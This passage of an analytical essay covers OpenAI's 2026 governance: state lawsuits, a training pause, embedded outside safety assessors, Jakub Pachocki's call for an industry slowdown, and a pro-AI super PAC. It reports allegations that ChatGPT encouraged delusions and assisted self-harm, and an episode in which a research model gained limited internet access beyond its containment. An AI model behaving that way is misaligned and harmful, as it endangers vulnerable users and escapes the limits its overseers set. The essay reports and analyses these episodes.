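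Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reported that the eight accused the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and in some cases assisted or failed to discourage suicide or violence. OpenAI says its protections for different age groups lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on common policies.

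No court has yet ruled on these allegations. If the states prove them, it will mean that OpenAI put a popular product ahead of its users' safety, which is close to what Leike said in 2024. The old board was defending a mission about AGI, however, and the allegations don't address how the company handles that.

### When OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI has also taken steps that suggest safety still matters there. From September 20 to October 1, 2026, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it did so after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When it resumed, it cut off live internet access during the training of its most advanced models and set up a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

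International Business Times' *OpenAI Paused The Release Of Its Latest Models Over Safety Concerns* (2026) described the episode as a pause in releases. That would have meant giving up sales, whereas pausing training means giving up some of a company's lead over its rivals, which is what the companies compete for above all. The article also reported an objection from Michael Sentonas, president of the security company CrowdStrike, that slowing down would not address the core security concerns. His point has some force here, because OpenAI fixed a failure of containment during those eleven days, and a company that cared only about money would want to fix that too.

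OpenAI also chose to pause without any outside order, and outsiders learned the details from the company. The agreements of November 2026 gave outsiders a larger and continuing role, with four organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, assessing OpenAI's safety work from inside the company. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

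Outside assessors address the problem that the old directors complained about. McCauley and Toner depended on Altman and his executives to learn what the company was doing, and they learned some of it by accident. An organization with its own people inside OpenAI depends less on the chief executive's candor. But assessors can only report and cannot fire anyone, and they work there under an agreement that OpenAI chose to sign.

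Jakub Pachocki is a surprising advocate of restraint. In November 2023 he was one of the three senior researchers who resigned when the board fired Altman, and he later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist. In September 2026 he called for the whole industry to slow down and said that no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed. His own department was speeding up at the time. Constantin (2026), in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, pointed out that on the same day OpenAI reported 3.1 "agent-workdays", or days of work by AI agents, for every human workday.

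Someone can sincerely want every lab to slow down and still not want to go first, because a lab that slows down alone may hand its lead to a competitor. The difficulty is agreeing on what to slow and checking that others have done it. In November, Pachocki suggested that a measure called perplexity might help labs coordinate (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*).

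Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. If a model typically gives the word that comes next a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is about ten. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to about five. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. Labs could in principle use it to track one another's progress, but they would have to agree on the test text and trust each other's results.

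Pachocki's position is evidence against a conflict between two fixed camps. He took Altman's side in 2023 and now argues for the kind of caution that early reports attributed to Altman's opponents. The question of who can restrain an AI company has persisted since the firing, but people have kept changing their positions on it.

### From the boardroom to the ballot

In November 2023, a handful of directors, the staff, Microsoft and the investors settled the board crisis among themselves. Most later disputes spread outside the company. Musk sued over the nonprofit in federal court and lost. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that the federal government should regulate such risks. Kokotajlo and another former employee publicly supported the bill, but the governor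 vetoed it.

Leading the Future is a super PAC formed in 2025 to elect candidates friendly to the AI industry in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Brockman, whom the old board had removed as its chairman on the day it fired Altman, and his wife promised the group $50 million, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also backed the group.

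The committee has spent tens of millions of dollars, and it campaigns against candidates who want stricter regulation of AI or limits on the industry's data centers, such as a moratorium on building them. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had sponsored a bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans. At the end of September 2026, the New York Times reported that Brockman was withdrawing his support after an intense backlash and would not give everything he had promised.

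Brockman and his wife pledged the money personally, so the super PAC shouldn't be attributed to OpenAI. Still, the episode is the clearest case of the fight over restraining the company continuing in politics. In 2023 a few directors tried to restrain OpenAI from within and failed. Three years later Brockman, its president, was helping to fund a campaign against people who wanted to restrain such companies by law, and he retreated under pressure from outside the company.

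In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, published in the New Republic a few days after the news about Brockman, Kate Aronoff (2026) argues that the public has focused on technology executives' opinions and moral character instead of how to regulate their companies, which suits the executives. A debate about Altman's honesty can go on for years without producing any rule that OpenAI has to obey.

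Her objection applies most strongly to the explanation of the firing that the evidence best supports, which is that the directors couldn't believe Altman. If that is why they dismissed him, his character is the story, and reporters who pursue it are doing what she warns about. Yet his honesty matters more when the law requires less of OpenAI. The company decided for itself when to pause training and what its assessors may see. As long as it makes those decisions itself, the public has to rely on what its leaders say.

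The objection applies less to Pahwa than to reporters who concentrated on Altman's truthfulness. His 2023 article's headline began with Altman but presented the firing as a small part of a conflict over the technology, and readers who accepted that would have had some reason to look next at courts and legislatures. His later work on advertising and religion also moved away from Altman's personality. But describing the conflict as a war can also distract readers, because they may ask which faction of the industry is winning when voters and legislators could be setting terms for all of them.
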